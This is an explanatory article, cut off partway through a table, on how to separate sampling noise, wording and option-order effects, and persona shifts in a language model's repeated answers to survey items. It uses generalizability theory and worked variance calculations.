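# Separating sampling noise from persona shifts in a language model's repeated survey answers

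## What can make a model's repeated survey answers differ

To find out which values, opinions or personality traits a large language model expresses, researchers often give it a questionnaire that social scientists wrote for people. They put each question and its answer options in a prompt and record the option the model returns. When they ask again, the answer may be different. The difference may be measurement error on one respondent, like two readings of one person's blood pressure a minute apart, or a difference between respondents, like the readings of two people. Depending on the study, one respondent may be a whole model, a character in the prompt, a prompt, or a single run of the model.

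An item from the World Values Survey illustrates why a model's repeated answers can differ. It asks whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be a good thing, a bad thing, or something the person doesn't mind. The item is one of ten behind a two-dimensional map of national cultures by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) put all ten to five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) also gives the item to language models, with the options numbered 1 (good thing), 2 (don't mind) and 3 (bad thing). The example below uses the same numbering.

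### From the prompt to the recorded answer

Suppose the prompt opens with the sentence that Tao and colleagues used, "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question," then gives the item, its three numbered options and an instruction to reply with only the number. Software first cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, as explained in Hydari and Iqbal's tutorial *The Token Not Taken* (2026). If the instruction works, the tokens "1", "2" and "3" get the highest scores where the answer belongs.

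A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving aside every token except the three options, the probability of option i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + exp(z₃/T)]

where zᵢ is the option's raw score, exp is the exponential function and T is the temperature, a positive number that the researcher can set. The division makes the three probabilities add up to one. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores before the exponential acts on them, and a high temperature narrows them. The method is older than language models: *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) traces it to work on probabilistic models from 1985. With invented scores of 1 for "good thing", 2 for "don't mind" and 0 for "bad thing", the formula gives these probabilities:

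| Temperature | Good thing | Don't mind | Bad thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.506 | 0.186 |

Each row is an answer distribution, meaning the probabilities that the model gives to the options under one prompt at one temperature. The options rank in the same order in all three rows, but their probabilities differ.

The software still has to pick an answer. If it samples, it generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the answer whose range contains that number. At temperature 1, a number below 0.245 yields "good thing", a number from 0.245 up to 0.910 yields "don't mind", and anything higher yields "bad thing". One run might produce 0.40 and the next 0.93, so the researcher records a 2 and a 3 from the same model, prompt and scores. Greedy decoding instead takes the most likely token every time, so the example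 always returns "don't mind". Setting the temperature to 0 usually means greedy decoding. The formula would divide by zero at that setting, and Hydari and Iqbal note that software handles it as a special case.

Greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt. Computers round after each addition, so a long sum can come out slightly different when the order of the additions changes. On a server that handles several requests at once, that order depends on the batch size. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how these rounding differences can reverse the top two tokens when their scores almost tie. In the example, "don't mind" leads by a full point, so rounding would not change the answer. How often such reversals matter depends on the model and the service. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats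 at temperature 0 gave different outputs about a quarter of the time with gpt-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time with llama3.1-8b, two small models from 2024. Those figures compare whole outputs, which have far more places to differ than a one-digit answer.

Researchers who can see the model's scores for each option may skip sampling. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) read the probability of each option token directly at the answer position. This keeps information that greedy decoding discards, since a greedy "2" looks the same whether its probability was 0.87 or 0.51. The method is simplest when the model answers immediately, and Schwager and colleagues switched off their models' reasoning. When a model writes out its reasoning first, each token it picks becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next one, so an early random choice can change the option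 scores.

The last step is recording the answer, and studies also differ in how they do this. When GPT-3.5-turbo refused to answer a question, Tao and colleagues recorded the answer as missing. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, scored any reply outside the answer codes as a 3, the midpoint of their five-point scale.

### Four changes to one item

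The simplest experiment is to send the same prompt a hundred times at temperature 1, using a fresh conversation each time so that earlier answers don't become part of the input. A draw is one answer from the model under a fixed prompt and fixed settings, and the variation between such draws is sampling noise. About 67 of the hundred draws should be "don't mind", 24 "good thing" and 9 "bad thing". If one option has almost all the probability, there is hardly any noise. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an early example in which Park, Schoenegger and Zhu repeated several nuanced social-science questions to GPT-3.5 and found zero or near-zero variation.

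Next, the researcher changes only the wording. A paraphrase rewords the item or the instruction and is meant to keep its meaning. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) turns the authority question into a list. The prompt names three possible changes in our way of life, with "Greater respect for authority" as the third, and asks for a rating of each. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses a set of paraphrases for every World Values Survey item. Even small rewordings can change a model's answers. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2025) reports that Oh and Demberg altered models' moral judgments by turning the instruction "Respond with one word only." into a polite question. Relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the judgments.

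Sampling draws from a fixed answer distribution, but paraphrasing the question changes the distribution itself. The new text produces new scores, and "good thing" may become the most likely answer. A thousand more samples with the old wording would estimate the old distribution more precisely but give no information about the new one. Temperature 0 doesn't help either. Tao and colleagues used it to make answers as close to deterministic as possible, ran each prompt once, and varied the wording instead.

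To test option order, the researcher restores the original wording and lists "bad thing" first. Three options allow six orders, but only two run from one end of the scale to the other. If the options are still numbered by position, "1" now means "bad thing", and the researcher has to convert the answer back before comparing. If the model answers "1" under both orders, its recorded opinion has flipped from one end of the scale to the other, most likely because the model favours the first option. A tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of what the item says is called a response bias. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) ran each questionnaire under 50 random answer orders to keep this bias from determining the result.

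The remaining change is to add an assigned persona, a character that the prompt explicitly tells the model to answer as. Tao and colleagues inserted a nationality into the opening sentence, so the prompt described an average human being "born in Thailand and living in Thailand". Sühr and colleagues assigned personas with a few lines of biography, among them a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga every day.

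An assigned persona can shift many answers together, and the cultural map shows how large that shift can be. Without a nationality, the average position of GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, was 4.10 units from Jordan. With a Jordanian persona it was 0.36 units away, so it must have moved at least 3.74 units. A persona can also move a model's answers away from those of the country it represents. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland without a nationality, but 2.43 units away with a Finnish persona.

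An implied persona is a character or perspective that the model takes from context without being told to, which makes it harder to spot than an assigned one. The language of a question may suggest a nationality, and a question formatted as code may suggest a programmer. A researcher who tidies up a prompt can therefore change the implied persona accidentally, and will probably log the change as one of format or wording.

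All four comparisons assume that the model does not change. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and answers collected before and after such an update come from two different models.

### One respondent or a population

Studies usually summarize the recorded answers in a few figures. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. With the answers coded 1, 2 and 3, the example has a mean of 1.85 at temperature 1. The variance measures the spread as the average squared distance from the mean, so it is 0 when all answers agree. In the example it is 0.12 at temperature 0.5, 0.31 at temperature 1 and 0.48 at temperature 2. Raising this software setting from 0.5 to 2 nearly quadruples the variance without changing the model's raw scores.

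The test-retest correlation measures how stable respondents' relative standing is when a group completes the same questionnaire twice. It is close to 1 if those who scored high the first time also scored high the second time, and close to 0 if the first scores don't help predict the second. If everyone scores one point higher the second time, the correlation is still 1. Computing it requires deciding which two scores belong to the same respondent, whereas a mean or variance can be computed from any set of answers.

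Sühr and colleagues asked whether GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, is one individual whose answers to a prompt vary somewhat, or whether its answer distribution is a population, with each answer coming from a different member. This is an open question for language models. On the first view, the hundred draws above come from one respondent who mostly doesn't mind more respect for authority, while on the second they come from a hundred respondents, nine of whom are against it.

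Sühr and colleagues found the literature divided over whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population, and they tried both views in their own experiments. Their example of the individual view is Binz and Schulz, who gave GPT-3 tasks from cognitive psychology. Their example of the population view is Santurkar and co-authors, who compare models' opinions with those of demographic groups. Kovač and colleagues reject the individual view and describe a model as a set of perspectives, with any prompt bringing out one of them. Lin holds that models are neither individual participants nor populations of independently varying individuals.

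People's survey answers also vary, and survey research has long accounted for this. *Answering the persona, not the person* draws on classical test theory, which writes an observed score as X = T + E, where T is the true score and E is the error. It also cites Zaller and Feldman, who hold that an answer averages over the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Both accounts assume there is a person who has a true score or a stock of considerations. An interviewer who returns a month later with a reworded question and reversed options is still questioning the same person. Studies with simulated respondents apply this assumption to language models, where the prompt has to define the respondent.

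Schwager and colleagues point out that the prompt in a language-model survey is the questionnaire, containing the instruction, the item and the options, but also defines who is taking the test. The prompt and the model's trained parameters together are both the instrument and the respondent. The model computes its scores from the whole text at once, and nothing separates the description of the respondent from the question, so rewording the prompt can change either the respondent or the question.

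The effect of a small wording change can be hard to tell apart from a change of persona. One of the ten opening sentences that Tao and colleagues tried replaces "an average human being" with "a world citizen". They count the two phrases as synonyms, and they saw no systematic pattern in the influence of particular wordings. But "world citizen" could also describe a character with cosmopolitan views and perhaps little fondness for authority. If the recorded answer moves from 1 to 2 under this sentence, the researcher cannot tell from that item alone whether the change is measurement error or a different persona. The other nine items offer some help, because a new persona should move several of them in a direction that fits it. Even that evidence can mislead, because a bias towards the first option also moves many answers at once.

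## One set of 2,000 answers counted in four ways

Whether a difference between two answers is measurement error depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics, is built around that choice. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set it out in 1972 in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. In this theory, the object of measurement is whatever the researcher wants to tell apart, such as the pupils in a school exam. A facet is a condition of measurement that the researcher could have chosen differently, such as the examiner or the set of questions. The exam is meant to measure differences between pupils, so differences that come from the examiner or the questions are error.

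Classical test theory uses a single term for all error. Generalizability theory divides that term among the facets and their combinations. Each source gets a variance component, the part of the total variance due to it. To decide what belongs in the error, the researcher has to say which other observations a decision maker would accept as substitutes for the one in hand. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* calls these the universe of admissible observations. In a language-model survey, a paraphrase belongs in that universe if the researcher would have been equally happy to use it, which excludes any paraphrase that brings out a different character.

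A facet is random if the researcher could swap its conditions for another set of the same size, as with five paraphrases chosen from many suitable ones. It is fixed if the study already contains every condition that the conclusions are about. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* treats the type of rater as fixed, with two conditions, the older adult and the proxy. Option order is fixed for a researcher who would only ever list a scale forwards or backwards, but random for one who would also shuffle it. In an intermediate case, the conditions come from a small, known set. *Increasing dependability of caregiver implementation fidelity estimates in early intervention* assumes a universe of six daily routines in which a caregiver might be observed. It treats most of its other facets as random, which gives more cautious estimates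 and suits conclusions that reach beyond the sample.

Jean Cardinet, Yvan Tourneur and Linda Allal argued that a researcher can make any facet the object of measurement, not just people, and treat the rest as sources of error. *Generalizability of High Frequency Oscillation Evaluations in the Ripple Band* does this with reviewers' judgments of whether short stretches of brain recording contain a fast oscillation. One analysis estimates how likely each stretch is to contain an oscillation, so the stretches are the objects and disagreement between reviewers is error. Another uses the same judgments to measure how strict each reviewer is, which makes the reviewers the objects.

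### The data set

Suppose a researcher gives a model the statement "Greater respect for authority would be a good thing" with five numbered options, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researcher writes 20 personas, 5 wordings of the question and 2 option orders, and draws 10 answers for each combination. Each pairing of a wording with an option order is a prompt form, so there are 10 prompt forms, 200 prompts and 2,000 answers. The model and temperature stay the same. The mean answer is 3.0.

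Each answer is a sum of effects:

answer = mean + persona + wording + order + persona-by-wording + sampling noise

One persona, a retired police officer, scores 0.7 above the overall mean of 3.0. One of the wordings lowers answers by 0.3 on average, and the reversed option order raises them by 0.2. The wording also affects some personas more than others, and this persona-by-wording interaction adds 0.1 for the police officer. The answer distribution under this prompt therefore has a mean of 3.0 + 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.7. If the model returns a 4 on one draw and a 3 on the next, sampling noise has contributed 0.3 to the first answer and −0.7 to the second.

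The variance components are as follows, with their square roots, the standard deviations (SDs), which are in points on the answer scale:

| Source | Variance component | SD |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Wording | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Option order | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Persona-by-wording | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Sampling noise | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and measured shares differ between studies. The example assumes that there are no other interactions and that the researcher knows the components exactly. In practice, the researcher must estimate them, usually by fitting a linear mixed model, a regression with a separate variance for each source.

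### Variance between and within respondents

The law of total variance splits the spread of a set of answers into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | R]) + E[Var(Y | R)]

Y is an answer and R is the respondent who gave it. E[Y | R] is a respondent's mean answer, so the first term on the right is the variance between respondents' means. The second is the average variance within a respondent. The total variance is 1.00 however the researcher defines a respondent, but the split between the two terms depends on that definition.

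If each of the 2,000 answers is counted as a separate respondent, no respondent has more than one answer, so all the variance lies between respondents and the between-respondent SD is 1.00. Sampling noise is then counted as diversity of opinion in a population.

If each prompt is a respondent, there are 200 respondents who each answer ten times. The same police officer persona counts as two respondents if it is given two wordings. A respondent's ten answers differ only through sampling noise, so the variance within respondents is 0.40. The other four components add up to a variance between respondents of 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.60, or an SD of 0.77.

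If each persona is treated as a respondent, 0.60 of the variance is within respondents and comes from wording, option order, the effects of both on particular personas, and sampling noise. The remaining 0.40 is between the 20 personas, which gives a between-persona SD of 0.63.

If the model is the only respondent, all the variance is within-respondent, and there is no between-respondent SD. The answers it gives as the police officer and as the other 19 personas all count as answers from that one respondent.

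The choice matters when researchers compare a model's spread of opinion with a human one. Suppose a survey of people gives an SD of 1.00 for this item. A researcher who counts answers would conclude that the model matches human diversity exactly, while one who counts personas would find the model's spread more than a third too narrow. Neither comparison is quite fair. Survey respondents usually answer once, in one prompt form, so the human SD includes moment-to-moment variation in each person's answers. The closest match in the example is one draw per persona in one form, which has a variance of 0.40 + 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.84 and an SD of 0.92.

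Changing the model's temperature can change some of these figures without affecting others. If a higher temperature doubled the sampling variance to 0.80 without moving any prompt's mean, the SD across answers would rise from 1.00 to 1.18, but the SDs across prompts and personas would remain 0.77 and 0.63.

### The standard error of the mean

The standard error describes how far the mean would typically move if the researcher repeated the study with a new sample. For independent respondents, it is the SD of their scores divided by the square root of the number of respondents. If each of the 2,000 answers is counted as a separate respondent, the standard error is 1.00/√2000 = 0.022.

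If each prompt counts as one respondent, its score is the mean of ten draws. Averaging divides the sampling variance by ten, so the scores have a variance of 0.60 + 0.40/10 = 0.64. The standard error of the mean score is √(0.64/200) = 0.057.

If personas are the respondents, each persona's score is the mean of its 100 answers. If the conclusions concern only these ten prompt forms, the researcher can treat the five wordings and two orders as fixed. Every persona answers all ten forms, so the wording and order effects shift every score equally and don't add to the variance between personas. The interaction is averaged over five wordings and the sampling noise over 100 draws. The scores therefore have a variance of 0.40 + 0.04/5 + 0.40/100 = 0.412, and the standard error of their mean is √(0.412/20) = 0.14.

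With the model as the only respondent, there is no between-respondent variance to put into the formula. The uncertainty has to come from the facets, and persona is now one of them. If all the facets are random, the researcher divides each component by the number of conditions that it averages over:

0.40/20 + 0.10/5 + 0.06/2 + 0.04/(20 × 5) + 0.40/2000
= 0.0200 + 0.0200 + 0.0300 + 0.0004 + 0.0002 = 0.0706

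The standard error is √0.0706 = 0.27. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean, so the four counts lead to these results:

| Who counts as a respondent | Respondents | SD between respondents | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.022 | 2.96 to 3.04 |
| Each prompt | 200 | 0.77 | 0.057 | 2.89 to 3.11 |
| Each persona (wordings and orders fixed) | 20 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 2.72 to 3.28 |
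| The model (all facets random) | 1 | none | 0.27 | 2.48 to 3.52 |

The formula for independent respondents doesn't suit the 200 prompts, because they overlap. Each persona appears in 10 prompts, each wording in 40 and each option order in 100. If one wording happens to push answers up, it raises 40 of the 200 scores. The figure of 0.057 would be right if the researcher had written a new persona, wording and option order for every prompt, and 0.022 would be right if all three had been new for every answer.

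Taking more draws widens the gap. With 100 draws per prompt instead of 10, the data set would have 20,000 answers and the standard error across answers would fall to 0.007. The standard error with all facets random would still be 0.27, because even with 10 draws sampling noise contributed only 0.0002 of the 0.0706 error variance. Option order has one of the smallest variance components but contributes the most, 0.0300, because the researcher used only two orders. If those two are the only orders of interest, the researcher can treat the facet as fixed and drop its contribution, which lowers the standard error to 0.20.

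A decision study uses variance components to compare possible designs in this way. In the example, doubling either the number of personas or the number of wordings would reduce the standard error from 0.27 to 0.25.

The standard error can be small even when the model counts as one respondent. If the researcher only wants the model's average over these 200 prompts, every facet is fixed and only sampling noise remains. The standard error is then √(0.40/2000) = 0.014, smaller than any in the table. Both 0.014 and 0.27 are correct standard errors for the same mean. The smaller one applies if the researcher reuses the same prompts, and the larger one if someone writes new personas and wordings and picks the orders again.

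The uncertainty also changes when the researcher compares two personas, and here it is smaller for the gap between them than for either one's mean. Generalizability theory distinguishes absolute error, which affects a score's position on the scale, from relative error, which affects the differences between scores. The police officer's mean over the ten prompt forms has an absolute error variance of 0.10/5 + 0.06/2 + 0.04/5 + 0.40/100 = 0.062, so its standard error is 0.25. If the researcher subtracts another persona's mean, the wording and order effects cancel because both personas answered the same forms. The difference has a variance of 2 × (0.04/5 + 0.40/100) = 0.024 and a standard error of 0.15.

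### Test-retest correlations

Test-retest correlations also measure relative position. If every respondent answers on two occasions, with one draw each time, the correlation is the covariance of the two scores divided by their variance. Only effects that differ between respondents and persist across both occasions add to the covariance. The variance includes everything that makes respondents' scores differ on one occasion.

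A respondent keeps the same persona, wording and order across the 200 prompts. The covariance is 0.60 and the variance is 1.00, so the correlation is 0.60. This is also the intraclass correlation (ICC) for prompts, the share of score variance between respondents.

The correlation between the 20 personas' scores on two occasions depends on how the prompt form changes. If every persona answers the same form both times, the wording and order effects are the same for everyone, so they add nothing to the covariance or variance across personas. The interaction between persona and wording still counts, because a persona that reacts strongly to this wording does so both times. The correlation is (0.40 + 0.04)/(0.40 + 0.04 + 0.40) = 0.44/0.84 = 0.52. If the researcher gives everyone a different wording on the second occasion, the personas' reactions to the first wording don't help predict their second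 scores. The covariance falls to 0.40 and the correlation to 0.48. Reversing only the option order for everyone would leave the correlation at 0.52, since the example has no interaction between persona and order.

Now suppose the researcher draws a new wording and a new order at random for every answer. Personas then differ on each occasion partly because they received different forms. The variance goes back up to 1.00 and the covariance is still 0.40, so the correlation is 0.40.

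| Respondents | Second occasion | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Same prompt | 0.60/1.00 | 0.60 |
| Personas | Same form for everyone | 0.44/0.84 | 0.52 |
| Personas | New wording for everyone | 0.40/0.84 | 0.48 |
| Personas | Wording and order redrawn for each answer | 0.40/1.00 | 0.40 |
| Personas, means of ten draws | Same form for everyone | 0.44/0.48 | 0.92 |
| Personas, deterministic decoding | Same form for everyone | no sampling noise | 1 |
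| One respondent | Any | no variance between respondents | undefined |

A model that is more sensitive to wording would look more reliable in the study across prompts and less reliable in the study across personas. If the variance due to wording were 0.50 instead of 0.10, the correlation across prompts would rise from 0.60 to 0.71, because the prompts would differ more from one another and each would keep its wording. The correlation across personas with redrawn forms would fall from 0.40 to 0.29.

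Psychometricians have separate names for some of these figures. *Beyond classical metrics* defines a coefficient of stability, for the same measure on several occasions, a coefficient of equivalence, for parallel forms given at about the same time, and a third coefficient that accounts for both kinds of error. The 0.52 is a coefficient of stability, while the 0.48 includes both sampling noise and a change of form. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) applies the distinction to language models, defining test-retest reliability as consistency across independent runs of the same prompt and parallel-forms reliability as consistency across prompts that differ in wording but have the same meaning.

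Averaging ten draws on each occasion cuts the sampling variance from 0.40 to 0.04, so the correlation with a fixed form rises to 0.92, although the personas are no more stable than before. Deterministic decoding removes sampling noise, so the correlation is 1 as long as the personas don't all give the same answer. In the review discussed earlier, Lin warns that the settings that give the highest reliability may be the least representative of a model's ordinary behavior. A correlation of 1 with a fixed form also doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. If the other components stayed the same without sampling noise, switching every persona to a new wording would give a correlation of 0.40/0.44 = 0.91. They might change, though, because greedy decoding returns the most likely option, not the mean of the answer distribution.

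A single respondent has only one pair of scores, so there is no variance between respondents and the correlation would be zero divided by zero. The researcher can still report how much the answers vary, for instance that draws from one prompt have an SD of 0.63. In Lin's workflow, repeated runs of a model that keeps no memory between calls are used to measure this variability, whereas retests of people measure how stable a trait is over time.

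The reliability a researcher reports also determines the highest correlation to expect between the scores and any other measure. Lin explains that this ceiling is the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.40 gives a ceiling of 0.63, and 0.92 gives 0.96. The higher ceiling applies only if the study that uses the scores also averages ten draws and keeps the form fixed. Published retest figures come from different designs, so they are hard to compare without knowing what changed between occasions.

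### The mean and the weights of the personas

The mean in the example is 3.0 under all four counts only because every persona gave 100 answers. When personas give unequal numbers of answers, the choice of what counts as a respondent can change the mean as well.

If two personas have mean answers of 2 and 4, the overall mean with equal weights is 3.0. If the first represents 80% of a population and the second 20%, the overall mean is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4, and the variance between personas falls from 1.00 to 0.64. Unequal weights can also arise by accident. If a researcher keeps 80 answers from the first persona and 20 from the second, perhaps because the rest were refusals, the mean across answers is 2.4 and the mean across personas is 3.0.

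Census figures can supply the weights for a simulated public. The right weights for "the model's opinion" are much less clear, because no census records how common each persona is within a model. If 20 personas are weighted equally, the mean depends on which personas the researcher listed. A list with more police officers would have a different mean, and extra draws wouldn't reveal the difference.

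This also limits what we can conclude from the standard error of 0.27. To treat persona as a random facet, the researcher has to regard the 20 personas as a sample from some larger set. If the researcher invented them, nobody can say exactly what that set is. The same applies to the wordings, although the set of reasonable paraphrases of one question is easier to imagine than the set of all characters.

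### Why 1,000 completions are not 1,000 participants

Lin's review lists counting by answers among the threats to valid statistics. Its example is a study that collects 1,000 completions (individual model outputs) at temperature 1.0 and analyses them as 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

On this argument, completions can be independent in a limited sense. If each one starts in a fresh context with the same prompt and settings, it may be an independent draw from the model's answer distribution. Someone who already knows that distribution learns nothing about the next draw from the last one. But all the completions depend on the same trained parameters and training history. Another completion therefore adds information only about that one distribution, while another person in a random sample adds information about how people differ, because each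 person has their own history.

The example's sampling variance is 0.40, so 1,000 draws from one prompt give a standard error of √(0.40/1000) = 0.02. This is the correct uncertainty for the mean of that prompt's answer distribution, but not for a group of people or for the model's answers under other prompts.

The average of many people's guesses is often accurate because their errors are independent and partly cancel, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds. Lin cites a 2023 study by Aher and colleagues in which simulated participants failed to reproduce this effect. In Lin's account, they behaved like one unified body of knowledge and didn't make independent errors. The models in the study are now old, and a group of agents with more varied personas might do better, but repeated sampling under one prompt cannot add knowledge that the model lacks.

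In the workflow paper, Lin puts the argument more practically by separating the unit of observation, which is a single response, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing the researcher independently samples or manipulates. Someone who reads 40 sentences in a psycholinguistics experiment produces 40 observations but is one participant. Analysing each response as though it came from a new participant is called pseudoreplication.

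The experimental unit is the model when a study compares several models, the prompt condition when it varies prompts, and the session or run when it tests repeated runs. Lin's rule against counting answers as people would therefore allow a researcher to count prompts in a study of how prompts affect answers, provided the analysis accounts for the overlap between them. The rule doesn't establish that the model is always the respondent. With fewer than five independent models, Lin recommends treating comparisons between them as descriptions of those models only.

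As a stopping rule for reliability tests, the same paper suggests repeating the questionnaire until the 95% interval for the mean score extends no more than, say, 0.2 points to either side on a five-point scale. With a sampling variance of 0.40, one prompt in the example would need 39 draws. The rule ensures this precision only for the mean under that prompt. If all the facets are treated as random, even the full set of 2,000 answers has an interval of 0.52 points to either side.

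Lin views a model as neither an individual participant nor a population, so statistics designed for either don't automatically apply. Averaging all 2,000 answers into one opinion treats differences between the police officer and the other personas as noise around a single attitude. Counting the answers as 2,000 people treats random token choices as differences in outlook. Lin asks researchers to justify such assumptions for each study rather than borrow them from research on people. The counts by prompt and by persona also need justification, since both depend on whether a new wording creates a new respondent.

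### What happens when intervals leave out a facet

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies generalizability theory to studies in which language models label texts, score other models' outputs or take benchmark tests. Its framework, Total Evaluation Error, divides each variance component by the number of conditions it is averaged over, as in the calculation that gave 0.27. Messing treats test items and prompt wordings as random because the researcher could have used others, and treats temperature and model as fixed because they are specific choices with no meaningful population to sample from.

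An interval's coverage is the share of repetitions in which it contains the value it is meant to estimate. A 95% interval should have a coverage of 95%. In a simulation, Messing computed ordinary intervals from the spread of the items alone, using one wording, one temperature and one judge (the model that does the scoring). Their coverage was 45% with 20 items and 5% with 2,000. Coverage was about 52% when the intervals also accounted for wording, about 84% with judges added, and close to 95% with temperature as well. Messing set the wording, judge and temperature effects to the same size to make each step visible, so the steps don't show which source matters most in practice.

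The same thing happens in the invented data set. If the target is the mean over all possible personas, wordings and orders, the interval from 2.96 to 3.04 is so narrow that intervals calculated this way would contain the target only about 13% of the time. With 20,000 answers, coverage would drop to about 4%, because the extra answers shrink the interval without bringing the mean closer to the target.

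Messing also measured coverage on real data. Four language models wrote texts on political topics, and three others, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 150 of these texts for conservatism on a scale from 1 to 5. Each judge rated each text eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. For each of the 45 combinations of wording, temperature and judge, Messing checked whether the interval contained the mean of the full design. Intervals that accounted for all the facets contained it in 93% of cases, and ordinary intervals in 49%.

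In this annotation task, the model judges rated texts rather than reporting their own opinions, so disagreement between them was error. The ordinary intervals left out the effect of wording, but wording accounted for only 0.46% of the variance and wasn't the main reason for their poor coverage. Messing attributes this to the judges, who differed in their average ratings (1.7% of the variance) and in which texts they found conservative (12.8%). Even 1.7% can matter, because a single judge's leaning doesn't average out over more texts. Differences between texts made up 72% of the variance, but averaging over 150 texts reduces their contribution to the variance of the mean to 72%/150, or about 0.5%.

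The size of the problem varied by task. When the judges classified responses as safe or unsafe, coverage was 93% with all facets and 80% without. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was 93% either way, although the ordinary standard errors were less than half as large as the full ones. These results show that leaving out a facet can make an interval miss the true value too often, but they don't establish that leaving out wording would do so in an opinion survey. Messing regards the estimates of wording's effect as a lower bound, because another language model generated the paraphrases and people might write more varied ones.

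Including every facet doesn't guarantee good coverage either. Messing finds that with only three wordings, a 95% interval based on estimated components covers the target 80% to 90% of the time. If a researcher had to estimate the order component in the invented data set from two orders, the interval from 2.48 to 3.52 would probably also be too narrow.

Messing left one data set out of the coverage comparison because its overall mean made little sense as a target. In it, three models judged two texts, A and B, and had to choose one. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose A in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the wording and temperature, GPT-4o in 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55% to 71%. The overall figure was 34%, which Messing describes as an average of three incompatible answers. A wider interval wouldn't have made that average a better target. Personas can cause the same problem in a survey. If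 half of them have a mean of 2 and the other half a mean of 4, the model's overall mean is 3, which describes neither half.

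## Are random draws from one prompt different respondents?

Counting all 2,000 answers as respondents makes sense only if a new draw from the same prompt can stand for a new person. An early study, Soatto's *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* (2022), took this view openly. Soatto asked people on the survey platform Prolific what hourly wage would be fair for a materials worker, and put the same question to OpenAI's GPT-3, whose interface could display the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Soatto suggests treating one such set of probabilities as a poll and each sampled answer as a "bot respondent", so a probability of 0.30 for $12 would mean that 30% of the bots consider $12 fair.

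GPT-3's answers varied far less than people's. When the question didn't mention a minimum wage, 99 people gave a mean of $19.55 with an SD of $5.39, while GPT-3 at temperature 0.8 gave a mean of $14.52 with an SD of $0.36. Soatto also reports an SD of $1.47 for runs at temperature 0, which must describe the displayed probabilities, since greedy decoding would give the same answer every time. Even $1.47 is little more than a quarter of the human SD. Soatto tried paraphrases as another source of diversity, but at temperature 0 they didn't change the top answer or the median, so the study relied on sampling.

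When the question mentioned an unrealistic minimum wage of $50, the people's answers split into two clusters, most near $58 and the rest near $22. GPT-3's answers also split, with most of the probability on the lower cluster. Soatto describes both as populations splitting. This is true of the people, because each person gave one answer and some followed the suggested figure while others didn't. But two clusters under one GPT-3 prompt could equally come from a single respondent who wavers between two answers.

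### Two readings of one probability

Psychometricians faced this ambiguity long before it came up with language models. Their item response models give the probability that a person with a certain ability answers a question correctly. In *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models* (1990), Paul Holland distinguished two ways to interpret this probability. If it is 0.7, the stochastic subject view is that each person with that ability has a 70% chance of getting the question right, as if people answered partly at random. The random sampling view is that 70% of the people with that ability get it right, and each person might give the same answer every time.

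The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld illustrated the stochastic subject view with a thought experiment in which an interviewer asks one man the same question again and again, and wipes his memory after each answer. Nobody can do this to a person, but a researcher can do something similar to a language model by opening a fresh conversation for every draw. Independent repetitions are easy to get this way, but it isn't clear that they belong to one respondent, as they would with a person.

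Answers to a single item cannot show whether the draws come from one respondent or several. Suppose a model agrees in half of its draws that greater respect for authority would be a good thing. This split could come from one undecided respondent who agrees half the time, or from two equally common respondents, one who always agrees and one who always disagrees. With the answers coded 0 and 1, the total variance is 0.25 in both cases, but it is all within the respondent in the first case and all between respondents in the second. More draws on the same item would not distinguish the two cases.

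### A test with two items

A second item can help. Suppose it states that children should learn obedience at home, and that the model also agrees with this in half of its draws. The two descriptions now predict different combinations of answers:

| Authority, obedience | One undecided respondent, independent draws | Two personas with fixed opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, agree | 25% | 50% |
| Agree, disagree | 25% | 0% |
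| Disagree, agree | 25% | 0% |
| Disagree, disagree | 25% | 50% |

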